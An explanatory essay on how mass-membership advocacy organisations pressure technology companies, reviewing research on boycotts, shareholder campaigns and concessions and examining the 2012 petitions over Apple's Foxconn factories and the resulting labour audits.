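# How mass-membership advocacy organisations have changed technology companies, and whether the same tactics could change frontier AI safety practices

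## What are mass-membership advocacy organisations, and how do they press companies?

A mass-membership advocacy organisation campaigns for a cause and draws its money, legitimacy or capacity to act from a large number of ordinary members or supporters. Such organisations include human-rights movements, civil-liberties groups, trade unions and online petition networks. For decades they have tried to change how technology companies make, sell and run their products, campaigning over conditions in phone factories, the sale of surveillance tools to repressive governments, the encryption of private messages and what social media platforms let people post. More recently, some have turned to the safety practices of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These practices are what the companies do to test, secure, restrict, disclose or hold back their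 models.

### Who counts as a member

David Karpf, who studies online campaigning at George Washington University, distinguished three meanings of "member" in a 2012 interview (Journalist's Resource, *Research chat*). The oldest groups counted people who came to meetings and took on jobs such as secretary. Later, the big American organisations counted anyone who wrote an annual cheque. Online groups such as MoveOn, an American progressive network, count everyone on their email list, many of whom don't know they are members. Published membership figures mix all three meanings, so they need to be interpreted with care.

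Amnesty International, the human-rights movement, says in *Who We Are* that it has more than 10 million people worldwide. According to *Our current membership and supporter figures* (2026), its British section had 74,336 members and regular givers in April 2026, and a linked trust had 56,905 regular givers. The section also reports 185,581 people who took action, for instance by signing petitions, and 1,328,441 social media followers, about 18 for each of its members and regular givers.

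The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends constitutional rights in US courts and legislatures, says in its annual report that it has 2,175 staff and 7 million activists and members (ACLU, 2025). It counts more than 700,000 activists in its volunteer network, People Power. Its membership grew from 400,000 to 1.84 million in the 15 months after Donald Trump's election in 2016, according to *The ACLU's Membership Has Surged* (Reints, 2018).

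The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that works on privacy, encryption and free speech online, is far smaller. Its leaflet for company donors, *Corporate Giving and Sponsorships* (2026), lists 32,000 annual members and 720,000 newsletter subscribers. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* lists 358,000 recipients for each newsletter, about half the leaflet's subscriber figure.

Unions differ because their members pay dues and can stop work together. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, claims nearly 15 million members in its *2025 Year-End Report* (2025). About 2 million of them joined in January 2025 with the Service Employees International Union, according to Fortune (2025). The federation's figure is high, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14.665 million union members in 2025 inside and outside the AFL-CIO, as People's World reported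 in *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles*. The federation must be counting people whom the Bureau leaves out, probably including retirees.

Petition networks have the loosest membership counts. Ekō, formerly SumOfUs, campaigns against corporate abuses by email and petition. Its funding page describes a community of ten million people, but it described itself as 20 million strong when it changed its name, and Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Eko* (2021) lists 22,823,008. Donations give a firmer idea of how many people are actively involved. In 2023 Ekō received about 314,000 online contributions averaging $19.39. Even if each came from a different person, only about 3 per cent of a ten-million list gave anything that year.

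An organisation's headline membership figure mostly measures how many people it can reach, and often only a small fraction of them will pay, strike or turn up. This gap is fairly new. In The American Prospect in 1999, the political scientist Theda Skocpol described an older American pattern of federations with local branches and elected officers. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, for example, had more than 826,000 members in 15,168 local clubs in 1955. From the 1960s, staff-run groups with national offices and mailing lists displaced such federations at the centre of public life. Members of the staff-run groups have less say over what the staff demand in their name, which matters when a company asks whom a campaigner speaks for.

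### Bodies without a mass membership

Organisations with no members do much of the work in a typical campaign. Change.org may have a vast number of users, but it is a service on which anyone can start a petition and run their own campaign. Ekō's staff, by contrast, choose a target and can ask the same supporters to act again next month. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examines phones and networks for traces of spyware, and its influence depends on the quality of its technical evidence. Auditors check whether factories or mines follow a code of conduct, and the company that buys the goods usually pays them. These supply-chain audits can inform a campaign, but they can also help a company deflect criticism. In *Recharge for Rights* (2024), a study of electric-car makers, Amnesty warned that outside audits sometimes replace a company's own search for risks in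 its supply chain.

*Replacing Members with Managers* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) found that staff-only groups did not displace membership groups among American peace, women's and human-rights organisations between 1965 and 1997, though they are sometimes said to have done so. Nor did staff-only groups grow as a share of the total. The number of membership groups in a field shaped how many staff-only groups people founded there, because members gave the professionals a base. The data stop before the petition networks appeared, but campaigns against technology companies often divide the work in a similar way, with experts finding the problem and a membership organisation making it hard for the company to ignore.

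### Tactics and the levers they pull

To make a problem harmful to a company, an advocacy organisation must act through something the company depends on, such as customers, advertisers, staff, investors or legal permission to operate. Ekō's *People and planet over profits* argues that large corporations rely on ordinary people as customers, employees and often investors, so those people can hurt a company by acting together. Advocacy organisations repeatedly use nine tactics.

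| Tactic | What campaigners do | Lever | Does it need large numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Collect signatures under a demand and deliver them to the company | Customers, weakly: signatures hint at lost sales | Yes |
| Consumer boycott | Ask people to stop buying or using a product until the company gives way | Customers | Yes, enough to dent sales or make managers fear it |
| Advertiser boycott | Persuade advertisers to stop buying space on a platform or in a publication | Advertisers | Fewer, though complaints from the public help to persuade advertisers |
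| Company ranking | Score competing firms on the same criteria and publish the order | Customers and investors, who can compare rivals | No |
| Investigation | Gather and publish evidence of harm | None directly; the evidence strengthens other tactics | No |
| Shareholder resolution | Use a shareholding to put a proposal to the vote at a company's annual meeting | Investors | Not to file one; winning takes large investors |
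| Staff protest | Employees sign letters, refuse work or walk out | Staff | Yes, among employees |
| Lawsuit | Ask a court to order a change or award damages | Legal permission | No |
| Lobbying for a law | Press legislators to require or forbid a practice | Legal permission | It helps, since legislators need votes |

Petitions are the most scorned tactic, and some of the scorn is deserved. Karpf (2014) concedes that digital signatures rarely change powerful people's decisions, but adds that the average paper petition achieved just as little. A petition is better understood as a first step that gives organisers a list of people who care about the issue. They can then ask those people to donate, write to an executive or raise a question at a shareholder meeting. MoveOn sends trial emails every day to find out which causes the people on its list will act on.

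A ranking works differently, by comparing a company with its competitors. In *Recharge for Rights*, Amnesty International gave 13 carmakers scores out of 90 for how well they reported looking for human-rights abuses in their battery supply chains. It used the companies' own publications, then invited each company to comment, which ten did. Mercedes-Benz scored highest, with 51, and the Chinese carmaker BYD lowest, with 11. Tesla had named mines that supply it, and Amnesty held this up as a model, which makes it harder for the other twelve to claim that such disclosure is impossible.

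Campaigners often press a company indirectly, by targeting others such as its advertisers, investors or suppliers, which may have less at stake and so less reason to resist. For example, Ekō wants to stop a crude-oil pipeline in East Africa and has targeted insurers, arguing that nobody can build the pipeline without them. Ekō reports that Munich Re, Riverstone and Enstar have pulled out.

Unions and civil-liberties groups rely on other tactics in the table. The AFL-CIO supported more than 100 contract campaigns and strikes in 2025, covering about 1.3 million workers. With allies, it also lobbied against a provision in that year's federal budget bill that would have overridden state and local AI regulation, and it takes part of the credit for the provision's removal. EFF filed 46 amicus briefs in 2025, which are legal arguments that an outsider submits to a court in someone else's case. Much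 of this work targets governments and affects companies only through the law.

### How far a concession goes

Scholars have studied when firms concede to campaigns, but "concede" can mean anything from issuing a press release to making a mine safer. A company makes a concession when it does, or promises to do, some of what a campaign demanded, and each concession reaches one of four levels.

1. Statement: the company publicly acknowledges the problem or promises to act.
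2. Policy: it adopts a written rule, with or without the means to enforce it.
3. Practice: its staff or suppliers do something differently.
4. Result: life changes for the people whom the campaign set out to help.

The carmaker study found less evidence at each successive level. All 13 companies had published human-rights policies, and Amnesty scored eight of them highly on policies and commitments. Only five gave even a moderate account of what they did to prevent or stop abuses, and two, Stellantis and Tesla, gave a moderate account of how they put harm right. Amnesty assessed what companies reported and did not try to measure whether any of it worked. Ekō's claim that it forced Apple to publish its first human-rights policy also concerns the second level, and does not cover what happened afterwards in the factories.

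Low-level concessions still have some value. The Stanford scholar Sarah Soule studied companies that responded to activism by setting up board committees on social responsibility or publishing reports on it. Neither response clearly grants what activists asked for, as Miller explains in *Sarah Soule* (2014), but both start discussion inside the firm and leave it more exposed to the next campaign. Critics can quote a written promise, but a company can easily withdraw it, so concessions at every level should be checked again some years later.

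### Did the campaign cause the change?

The hardest part is attribution, or judging how far a campaign caused a company to change. Karpf calls it nearly impossible to establish the immediate impact of advocacy groups, because clear wins are rare and many groups campaign at once. The organisations are poor judges of their own impact, as they list their victories on the pages where they ask for donations. Three tests help with attribution.

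1. Did the change follow the demand? A company cannot have yielded to a campaign that had not begun. Passing this test proves little, since plenty of things happen after a petition.
2. Does the change match what the campaign asked for? A match on an unusual and specific demand is good evidence. A match on "do better" is almost none.
3. Is there a rival explanation, such as a new law, a scandal, a competitor's move or a plan the company already had?

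Rupert Murdoch's attempt to take full control of the British broadcaster BSkyB shows why the third test matters. The petition networks Avaaz and 38 Degrees campaigned against the bid with online actions, leaflets and street protests, and his company, News Corporation, withdrew it. The withdrawal followed the campaign's demand and matched it exactly. But in July 2011 the public learned that journalists at the *News of the World*, a Murdoch newspaper, had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's phone, and the main parties in Parliament turned against the bid within days. The scandal alone could well have ended the bid. The World Today's *Key web-based campaigns* (2012) makes the modest claim that the campaign helped to mobilise and give shape to the opposition, which seems about right.

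The timing of a company's decision can also make a campaign look more influential than it was. Ekō recounts that its members paid for Alaskan Native leaders to fly to London and urge the mining company Rio Tinto to abandon the proposed Pebble Mine, and that Rio Tinto announced its exit the day before they landed. A company that size is unlikely to have made such a decision overnight because a delegation was coming. Anglo American, a bigger partner in the project, had left in 2013, so the mine's prospects were already poor. Ekō's pressure may have had some influence over the preceding months, but the coincidence of dates is weak evidence of it.

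### What do the members add?

Even where a campaign did cause a change, its members may not have been the reason. For each case, it is therefore also necessary to ask what the members contributed that a small expert group could not. Half a dozen researchers can run an investigation or compile a ranking, and one law firm can bring a lawsuit, but a strike or a consumer boycott needs a great many people.

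EFF gives two reasons for having members. The first is that their donations keep it independent. About 60 per cent of its revenue in a recent year came from individuals, and a quarter of the total came from people who gave less than $1,000, so no single donor can dictate its positions. EFF does accept company sponsorship, whereas Ekō refuses corporate and government money and drew 77 per cent of its $9.06 million income in 2024 from individuals. The second reason is that members give EFF more influence. It argues that judges and legislators listen more closely when it tells a court or Congress that it speaks with 30,000 voices. This claim comes from a fundraising appeal, and EFF offers no test of it. It is more plausible for legislators, who face elections, than for judges.

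Members' financial contribution is easier to demonstrate, and it complicates the question of whether a campaign needed its members. A lawsuit may look as if it needed only three lawyers, when thousands of small donations paid their salaries for the years the case took.

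## When do companies give in to campaigns?

Scholars use the term "private politics" for campaigns that press a company directly instead of asking a government to regulate it. They usually start from the assumption that a company gives in when it expects the campaign to cost more than the concession would. The cost of a campaign is hard to measure, and researchers have looked for evidence of it in boycotts, shareholder votes and share prices.

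### The bargaining model

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models a campaign mathematically as a demand, a reward that campaigners promise if the firm meets the demand, and a harm that they threaten if it refuses. The reward might be a public endorsement, and the harm a boycott or a run of bad publicity. The campaigners make one offer, which the firm can accept or reject.

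Let P₀ be the firm's profit if it carries on as before, P₁ its profit if it meets the demand, r the value of the reward and h the size of the harm. The firm concedes if

P₁ + r ≥ P₀ − h

In other words, it concedes if the profit it would lose by giving way, P₀ − P₁, is no more than r + h.

In this formula, the harm from refusing is certain. Real managers have to estimate it by multiplying each possible loss by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting a demand would cost a company $40 million, and its managers see a 30 per cent chance of losing $50 million to a boycott if they refuse. The expected loss is $15 million, so they refuse. Then a regulator starts looking at the same practice, and the managers see a 20 per cent chance of a $200 million legal penalty. The expected cost of refusing rises by $40 million to $55 million, and the company concedes.

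This calculation assumes that conceding removes the threat. If the company still faced a 10 per cent chance of the penalty after conceding, it would save only $35 million by giving in, less than the concession would cost, and it would refuse again. The boycott alone would have been enough only if the managers had thought it at least 80 per cent likely to hurt the company. Newspapers might well credit the boycott, even though the legal threat accounted for $40 million of the $55 million.

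Baron and Diermeier offer an explanation for why campaigners threaten harm more often than they offer rewards. In their model, campaigners can't tell beforehand whether a firm responds to pressure or refuses whatever happens. They have to deliver a reward only if the firm gives way, and carry out a threat only if it doesn't, so a threat against a firm that will probably yield is unlikely to need carrying out. Suppose that threats and rewards take equal resources to deliver, and that campaigners see an 80 per cent chance that the firm is the responsive kind. By the formula in the paper's main example, they should then threaten four times as much harm as they offer in reward. Rewards also make the objectionable business more profitable, which can draw investment into it.

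Companies have reason to look stubborn, because campaigners make larger demands of firms that give way easily. A company can also reform before anyone campaigns against it, but campaigners may treat the reform as a new starting point and ask for more. A company that foresees this has little reason to reform early, and it will fight a campaign that it might otherwise have settled. Long-lived advocacy organisations have the advantage of a motive to keep their promises, because they will need companies to believe them next time.

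A company may still reform early to send campaigners towards a competitor. When several firms are possible targets, each wants to look better than the others, and a threat against one can move a whole industry. Amnesty's ranking of carmakers relies on this rivalry. Campaign groups can also help one another unintentionally. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes an online experiment in which a cooperative group received higher offers as a more confrontational group became able to do more harm. A group that signs an agreement with a company may therefore owe much of it to a more confrontational group that the company refused to meet.

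The model also suggests that campaigners will choose firms where a campaign is cheap, public support is strong and fighting back is expensive. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, built a similar model around features of firms that outsiders can observe, and tested it on American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003. According to the summary in *The Impact of NGO Campaigning on Firms' Stock Performance* (Sinha, 2019), they found that activists were more aggressive towards larger and more polluting firms with smaller capital reserves. The finding about reserves fits the model, because a company with less money in reserve finds a long fight harder to afford.

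### Boycotts threaten reputation more than sales

Much of the evidence on boycotts comes from Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts reported in major American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. A quarter of the boycotted companies conceded, according to the summary on King's Scholars Strategy Network page.

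King expected boycotts to work by threatening a company's sales or reputation through press coverage, and expected companies whose sales or reputation were already falling to give in more readily. King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a great deal of coverage, and that coverage made more difference when the company's reputation had recently declined.

The typical boycott has little effect on sales, and media attention does more than petition signatures to make one effective, as King explains in *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research). Some organisers plan on this basis. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, boycotted Heinz's Star-Kist tuna because the company's fishing methods killed dolphins. Its director did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce revenue, according to McDonnell and King's *Keeping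 up Appearances* (2013). Heinz wanted the public to see it as healthy and caring, and the director thought that a reputation for slaughtering dolphins would ruin that image. For a petition network, a million signatures may be most useful as a reason for journalists to write about the company.

King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* uses share prices as one measure of the damage from 133 boycotts of 177 firms in the same period. Shares fell an average of half a per cent after campaigners announced a boycott, the Kellogg School of Management reports. Where the boycott lasted, they fell 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements all brought a boycott more coverage, but none of them affected the initial fall in the shares, which depended more on which company the campaigners had chosen.

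Sinha found a much smaller effect in a much larger sample of 7,729 campaign events against 405 American listed firms from 2010 to 2015. The data came from Sigwatch, a consultancy that tracks activist campaigns around the world. For each event, Sinha compared the firm's share price with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. The average fall was 0.1 per cent. The fall was 0.26 per cent for environmental campaigns, while campaigns on other issues had no statistically significant effect, which is discouraging for anyone campaigning over surveillance, encryption or content moderation.

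For a company worth $50 billion, a fall of 0.1 per cent is $50 million and a fall of half a per cent is $250 million. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. National newspapers had covered all of King's boycotts, whereas Sigwatch records any new allegation or target that a campaign group announces, including many that few investors would hear about. The two sets of data also come from different decades.

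Other results disagree too. Sinha describes a study by Capelle-Blancard and Petit, who followed 100 large firms from 2002 to 2010 and found that shares did not respond to news from campaign groups. They attribute this to investors discounting such news as partisan. But Couttenier and Hatte found that shares fell 2 per cent for companies sponsoring events such as the Olympics and the football World Cup while the events had worldwide attention.

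Surprise seems to matter. In Sinha's data, firms that campaigners rarely targeted generally lost more, and small local groups did more damage than large international ones. *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007), an earlier study of protests, also found that shares fell further when protesters revealed something investors did not expect. A large membership organisation that criticises the same company every month may therefore get plenty of coverage while telling investors nothing new.

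### Protest combined with other pressure

The invented company gave in only when a legal threat was added to the boycott, and there is evidence that real campaigns can work in a similar way. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon and colleagues, 2016) examines wide-ranging campaigns that movement organisations ran against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which involves recording whether certain conditions were present in each case, such as a well-known brand or help from the government, and then looking for combinations that regularly go with a given outcome. The method suits conditions that matter only in combination with others, because an average across all campaigns might hide their effect.

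Far-reaching protest helped campaigners when it targeted a highly visible firm and came with supportive state action or heavy media scrutiny. Campaigners also won in other ways, and some combinations of conditions led to outcomes more favourable to the firms.

This kind of comparison can't show how much each condition adds, or who deserves the credit when a government acts. Protesters may have brought the government in, in which case the legal pressure was part of their achievement, or officials may have been planning to act already. Deciding between these explanations is the rival-explanation test from the previous section, and it requires a close history of the individual campaign.

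### Companies that respond without conceding

Companies often respond to a campaign without fully giving in. In 1990 a group called Christian Leadership for Responsible Television boycotted Burger King for sponsoring programmes the group considered indecent. After two months the company took out expensive newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

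McDonnell and King (2013) tested whether companies habitually respond to boycotts by promoting their good works. They studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and tracked the companies' "prosocial claims", which are public statements about things like gifts to charity or help for the environment. These claims need not relate to the campaigners' complaint, and they dilute the bad publicity without admitting that the complaint was justified. Firms made significantly more of them after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott received more media attention, when the firm had a higher reputation and when it had made many such claims before. However, firms with both a high reputation and a long record of such claims were less likely to react, apparently because they felt safe.

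Press coverage therefore makes a concession more likely, as King found, but it also leads companies to do more public relations. When a company makes many announcements, it is worth checking whether any of them meets the campaign's demand.

Some defensive measures, such as board committees and reports on social responsibility, help later campaigners. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) tracked boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues at 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009, and recorded which firms created a committee or began publishing reports. Firms that faced more challenges in one year were more likely to take one of these steps in the next.

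Few of the reports were direct concessions. Shareholders filed 194 proposals asking for better reporting, but only three were followed by a company's first report in the next year. The other companies that published reports seem to have been defending themselves against criticism in general.

McDonnell and colleagues then asked whether these firms treated later challengers differently. A company that receives a shareholder proposal can agree to it, let shareholders vote on it or ask the US securities regulator for permission to leave it off the ballot. The researchers scored each firm on its responses, from −1 if it tried to block every proposal to +1 if it agreed to them all. They matched 121 cases of firms that had created a committee or report with 121 similar firms that had not, and compared their scores from the year before and the year after.

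The scores of firms with a committee or report rose by about 0.23 relative to those of firms without one, and a similar gap remained four years later. But the scores of firms without one fell by about 0.15 over the first period, so the others rose by less than 0.1. The committees and reports seem to have done more to keep companies from becoming more hostile to campaigners than to make them friendlier.

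Nike went further. Campaigners accused it of using sweatshop labour from the 1970s to the 1990s, and it first replied that it did not own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities with Nike contracts, it adopted a code of conduct for the factories in 1999 and audited them over 600 times in the next five years. In 2001 it created a board committee and an annual report. Since then it has agreed to most of its shareholders' social proposals. The audits are a change in practice, but they don't show what happened to the workers.

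### Campaigning before the annual meeting

Shareholder proposals hardly ever pass, and boards can ignore those that do. McDonnell and colleagues cite a count of 1,181 proposals to the 250 largest American companies between 2006 and 2014, of which four won a majority. Filers mostly hope to make a deal, and they withdraw the proposal before the vote if the company agrees to act.

*NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) examines when campaigns help such proposals. The January 2026 version uses Sigwatch data again, covering 2,512 campaigns by 731 groups against 523 firms in the United States between 2010 and 2021. Campaigns were five to six times as common in the week of a company's annual meeting as in other weeks, although most shareholders have already voted by then. At Microsoft's 2023 meeting, holders of more than 85 per cent of the eligible shares had voted in advance.

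The study compared the timing of campaigns with the outcomes of 4,477 shareholder proposals on environmental and social questions. It counted a proposal as successful if shareholders withdrew it before the meeting or a majority voted for it, and about a third succeeded. Campaigns on the same subject as a proposal raised its chance of success by about 15 percentage points when launched two or six months before the meeting, compared with campaigns launched earlier. Campaigns launched three months before the meeting raised the vote in favour, normally about 24 per cent, by nearly 7 percentage points. Those launched six months before did not raise the vote, which suggests that they worked by helping shareholders reach a deal with the company.

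Fioretti and colleagues interpret the peaks at six and two months as an early stage of bargaining and a late stage of gathering votes. This is plausible, but two peaks with weaker months between them could also be partly chance. In a stricter comparison that controlled for anything specific to the firm or the campaign group in a given year, a campaign on the same subject made no detectable difference by itself. It seemed to help when the group had run more campaigns before, but that result was only weakly significant.

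New groups tended to campaign on the day of the meeting, and experienced groups earlier. Campaigning on the day brings publicity, and among American groups founded after 2000 it also increased donations, while older groups saw no noticeable gain. A group that lives on small donations has a reason to campaign when it pleases supporters, even if another time would have more influence on the company. This incentive weakens once the group is well known.

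After early campaigns by the more experienced groups, firms' ratings for environmental and social performance rose by about 2 per cent over the following year. Agency ratings don't directly measure results for the people affected, and companies may have improved their reporting rather than their behaviour. Sales did not change, regardless of when the campaign took place, which fits King's view of boycotts. Campaigns worked best at companies with moderately concentrated ownership. A few dominant owners can decide for themselves, and thousands of tiny ones seldom get involved, so campaigners are most useful in between, where they help investors act together.

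### Workers and companies that nobody targeted

Most of these studies cover only what the company did. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), looked instead at wages in Indonesia, where campaigners in the 1990s targeted factories making textiles, shoes and clothes for foreign brands. They compared these factories with other manufacturers. In the same years, US government pressure over labour rights contributed to a doubling of Indonesia's minimum wage, so Harrison and Scorse had to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the higher minimum wage.

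"Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism" found that the campaigns led to large increases in real wages at the targeted factories. Profits and investment fell and smaller factories became more likely to close, but total employment did not fall significantly. This is much stronger evidence of a campaign's effects than a company's announcement. The study was possible because Indonesia regularly surveyed its factories, including those that campaigners had never heard of. There are no comparable data for campaigns over privacy or online speech.

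Campaigns can also affect organisations that nobody has targeted. *Social Activism and Practice Diffusion* (Forrest Briscoe, Abhinav Gupta and Mark Anner, 2015) examines a student campaign to make American universities penalise a clothing supplier over labour rights. Students used disruptive tactics, such as sit-ins, at some universities and presented evidence of abuses at others. Universities were more likely to follow another's example when it rested on evidence. When a university had acted under disruption, outsiders could attribute its decision to the disruption and learn little about whether the policy was right. Companies may care less than universities about the reasons for a decision. Still, a campaigner who wants a whole industry to change may need a different tactic from one who wants a quick concession from a single firm.

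### Why the success rates may mislead

King's 25 per cent is close to the 22.4 per cent that McDonnell and colleagues found for 210 boycotts. But both figures come from boycotts that appeared in the news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (UT News, 2017) reports that the six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, or about a dozen a year.

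Suppose, again with invented figures, that newspapers covered 100 boycotts, 25 of which won something, and ignored another 300, 15 of which succeeded. A researcher working from newspapers would report a success rate of 25 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent. The real number of unreported failures is unknown. Newspaper coverage can also understate success, since a company may quietly settle with campaigners before any journalist hears of the dispute.

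If campaigners pick companies that are likely to yield, as Baron and Diermeier's model predicts, their success rate will also overstate how often companies in general would yield. The evidence on whether they do this is mixed. In the data on 300 firms, those with a record of trying to block shareholder proposals faced an average of 0.22 boycotts a year, and those with a record of agreeing faced 0.08. The resistant firms were also larger and received more press attention, so campaigners seem to target famous companies even when those companies tend to resist.

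Fioretti and colleagues tried two checks. First, they found that as groups gained experience, they did not move on to companies that differed noticeably in size, ratings or ownership. The second check used the Fashion Transparency Index, a ranking that the campaign group Fashion Revolution published each April from 2016 to 2019 to mark the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse. Because the anniversary fixed the date, the group could not pick the most promising moment for each company. The effects resembled those in the main sample, though this check covered only 97 listed firms.

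Campaigns also overlap. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026), which examines how firms respond to campaigns by taking public positions, leaves out any campaign that came within six months of another against the same firm. This makes it easier to separate the campaigns' effects, but it also leaves out the companies under the heaviest pressure, including those that membership organisations care about most.

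Researchers have usually had to code whether a company conceded to a boycott as a yes or a no, based on what the company announced. McDonnell and colleagues point out that this puts a firm that fights a boycott in the same category as one that ignores it. It also groups together all four levels of concession. Fioretti and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because they count a withdrawn proposal as a success whether or not the company later keeps its side of the bargain.

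In one case from King's data, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement, as the coalition had demanded, and announced plans to increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35 per cent. The public could see that the advertisement was gone, but checking the spending would have meant examining Toyota's accounts some years later.

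## What did the petitions about Apple's factories change?

Early in 2012, about 250,000 people signed petitions asking Apple to improve conditions in the Chinese factories that assembled its phones. Their main concern was Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that was China's largest private employer, with 1.2 million workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Who's guarding Apple's Foxconn chicken coop?*. The campaigners claimed victory within days of delivering the signatures, because inspectors had gone into Foxconn's factories.

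### Did the petitions bring in the inspectors?

Other groups had criticised Foxconn for years before 2012. Students and Scholars Against Corporate Misbehaviour (SACOM), a research group in Hong Kong, helped document unpaid overtime there in 2009. It also warned Apple about combustible aluminium dust at Foxconn's Chengdu plant. According to Scott Nova and Isaac Shapiro in the Economic Policy Institute's *Polishing Apple*, Apple did nothing until an explosion killed four workers. In 2011 two networks, GoodElectronics and makeITfair, ran a campaign called "Time to bite into a fair Apple".

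- 6 January: The American radio programme *This American Life* broadcast the performer Mike Daisey's account of visiting a Foxconn factory, as KQED later reported.
- 13 January: Apple announced that it was joining the Fair Labor Association (FLA), which inspects factories against a code of conduct and takes funding from companies.
- 25 January: The New York Times published a long exposé of conditions at Foxconn. Change.org gives the same date for a petition by Mark Shields, an Apple customer in Washington.
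- 31 January: A separate petition by SumOfUs, the network now called Ekō, had nearly 40,000 signatures, as Tsukayama (2012) reported in *Petition calls for "ethical" iPhone 5*.
- 9 February: Just over a dozen protesters took the combined signatures to Apple's shop in Grand Central Terminal, New York. Journalists outnumbered them, according to Engadget's *Apple Store employees accept petitions from protesters* (2012).
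- 13 February: Apple announced that FLA inspectors had started work at Foxconn that morning.

Given these dates, the petitions cannot be the reason Apple joined the FLA. In *Apple: Protect Workers Making iPhones in Chinese Factories*, Shields had already welcomed the monitoring as an "awesome step". He also asked Apple to produce a plan to protect workers during product launches, when he said injuries and suicides rose, and to publish the FLA's results, with the names of the suppliers and their violations. SumOfUs wanted Apple to open its factories to independent audits and overhaul its suppliers' treatment of workers in time for the iPhone 5.

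When the inspections began, SumOfUs's director said in a press release that the announcement showed "the pressure is getting to Apple". The same press release called the FLA a corporate mouthpiece, so SumOfUs was claiming credit for inspections it did not trust. Engadget's *Protesters claim credit for Apple's January announcement of FLA inspections* pointed out that Apple had announced the partnership a month earlier, and concluded that the petitions had achieved nothing Apple wasn't already planning.

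Engadget was right about the FLA membership but probably overstated its case. In *Fair Labor Association Begins Inspections of Foxconn* (2012), Apple thanked the FLA for taking the "unusual step" of identifying the factories in its reports. Shields had made that specific demand less than three weeks before, so the petitions may have had some influence on the decision to name the factories. However, the New York Times exposé gave Apple the same reason to be open, and the inspectors must have planned such a large survey before the signatures arrived. If campaigners did bring Apple into the FLA, it was more likely SACOM and the networks that had pressed the company for years.

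In March, *This American Life* retracted the broadcast that had prompted Shields's petition. Its episode *Retraction* (2012) explained that Daisey had fabricated many of his experiences in China. Shields replied in an update that the underlying issues were still the same. The FLA's findings on hours and pay largely support him, but he had wrongly written that China had no labour laws to protect these workers. Chinese law capped overtime, and Foxconn was breaking the cap. His petition therefore left out an obvious demand, that Foxconn obey the law.

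### What the auditors found

For three weeks from 13 February, researchers from the Fair Labor Association (FLA) surveyed groups of workers in classrooms at three Foxconn factories, Longhua and Guanlan in Shenzhen and the plant in Chengdu. They collected 35,166 valid responses from a workforce of 288,800 on Apple's lines, according to the FLA's *SCOPE Workforce Perception and Satisfaction Report*. Workers reported an average week of 56 hours. Nearly half had at some point worked 11 or more days in a row.

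Chinese law allows 40 ordinary hours a week and 36 hours of overtime a month, which comes to about 49 hours a week. Apple and the FLA used a limit of 60. Working 60 hours every week means more than 80 hours of overtime a month, over twice the legal maximum.

Many workers did not want shorter hours, because they needed the money. About 64 per cent said their pay did not cover their basic needs. Some 34 per cent wanted to work longer to earn more, while 18 per cent thought their hours were too long. Cutting overtime without raising hourly pay would leave many workers poorer.

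At the end of March, Foxconn agreed to cut working hours to the legal limit by July 2013, hire many more workers and protect the pay of those whose overtime it cut (MacRumors, *Fair Labor Association Reaches Agreement with Foxconn on Working Hours and Pay*). The FLA sent assessors back three times to check progress on a 360-item action plan. The table compares the main promises with the situation in December 2013, using the FLA's final report, reproduced by HR Gazette, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Apple Fails to Deliver on Key Labor Rights Promises*.

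| Promise in early 2012 | Position in December 2013 | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working weeks within 60 hours | Foxconn did so, except in seven weeks at Guanlan | Practice |
| Keep overtime within the legal 36 hours a month by July 2013 | Foxconn wrote the limit into its rules, but more than half of workers exceeded it on average | Policy |
| Pay for all overtime | Foxconn had paid in 30-minute blocks and now paid in 15-minute blocks | Practice, in part |
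| Bring student internships within the rules | The three factories had used no interns since January 2013 | Practice |
| Give workers a "genuine voice" | Workers held between 29.5 and 41 per cent of union committee seats, and managers held the rest | Practice, in part |
| Protect pay as hours fall | The FLA reported no progress | Statement |
| Pay workers what Foxconn owed them for past overtime | The FLA had confirmed that no back pay was coming | Statement |
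| Study what wage would cover basic needs | No study appeared | Statement |
| Inspect Quanta and Pegatron, which also assembled Apple products | No reports appeared | Statement |

Some workers' hours did fall enough to count as a changed result. At Longhua, the share working more than 36 hours of overtime a month fell from 77 per cent in the first investigation to 67 per cent in 2013, and at Guanlan it fell from 80 to 56 per cent. The comparison is rough because overtime varies with the season. At Chengdu, 5 per cent of workers exceeded 36 hours between March and June 2013, but around 80 per cent did from July to October.

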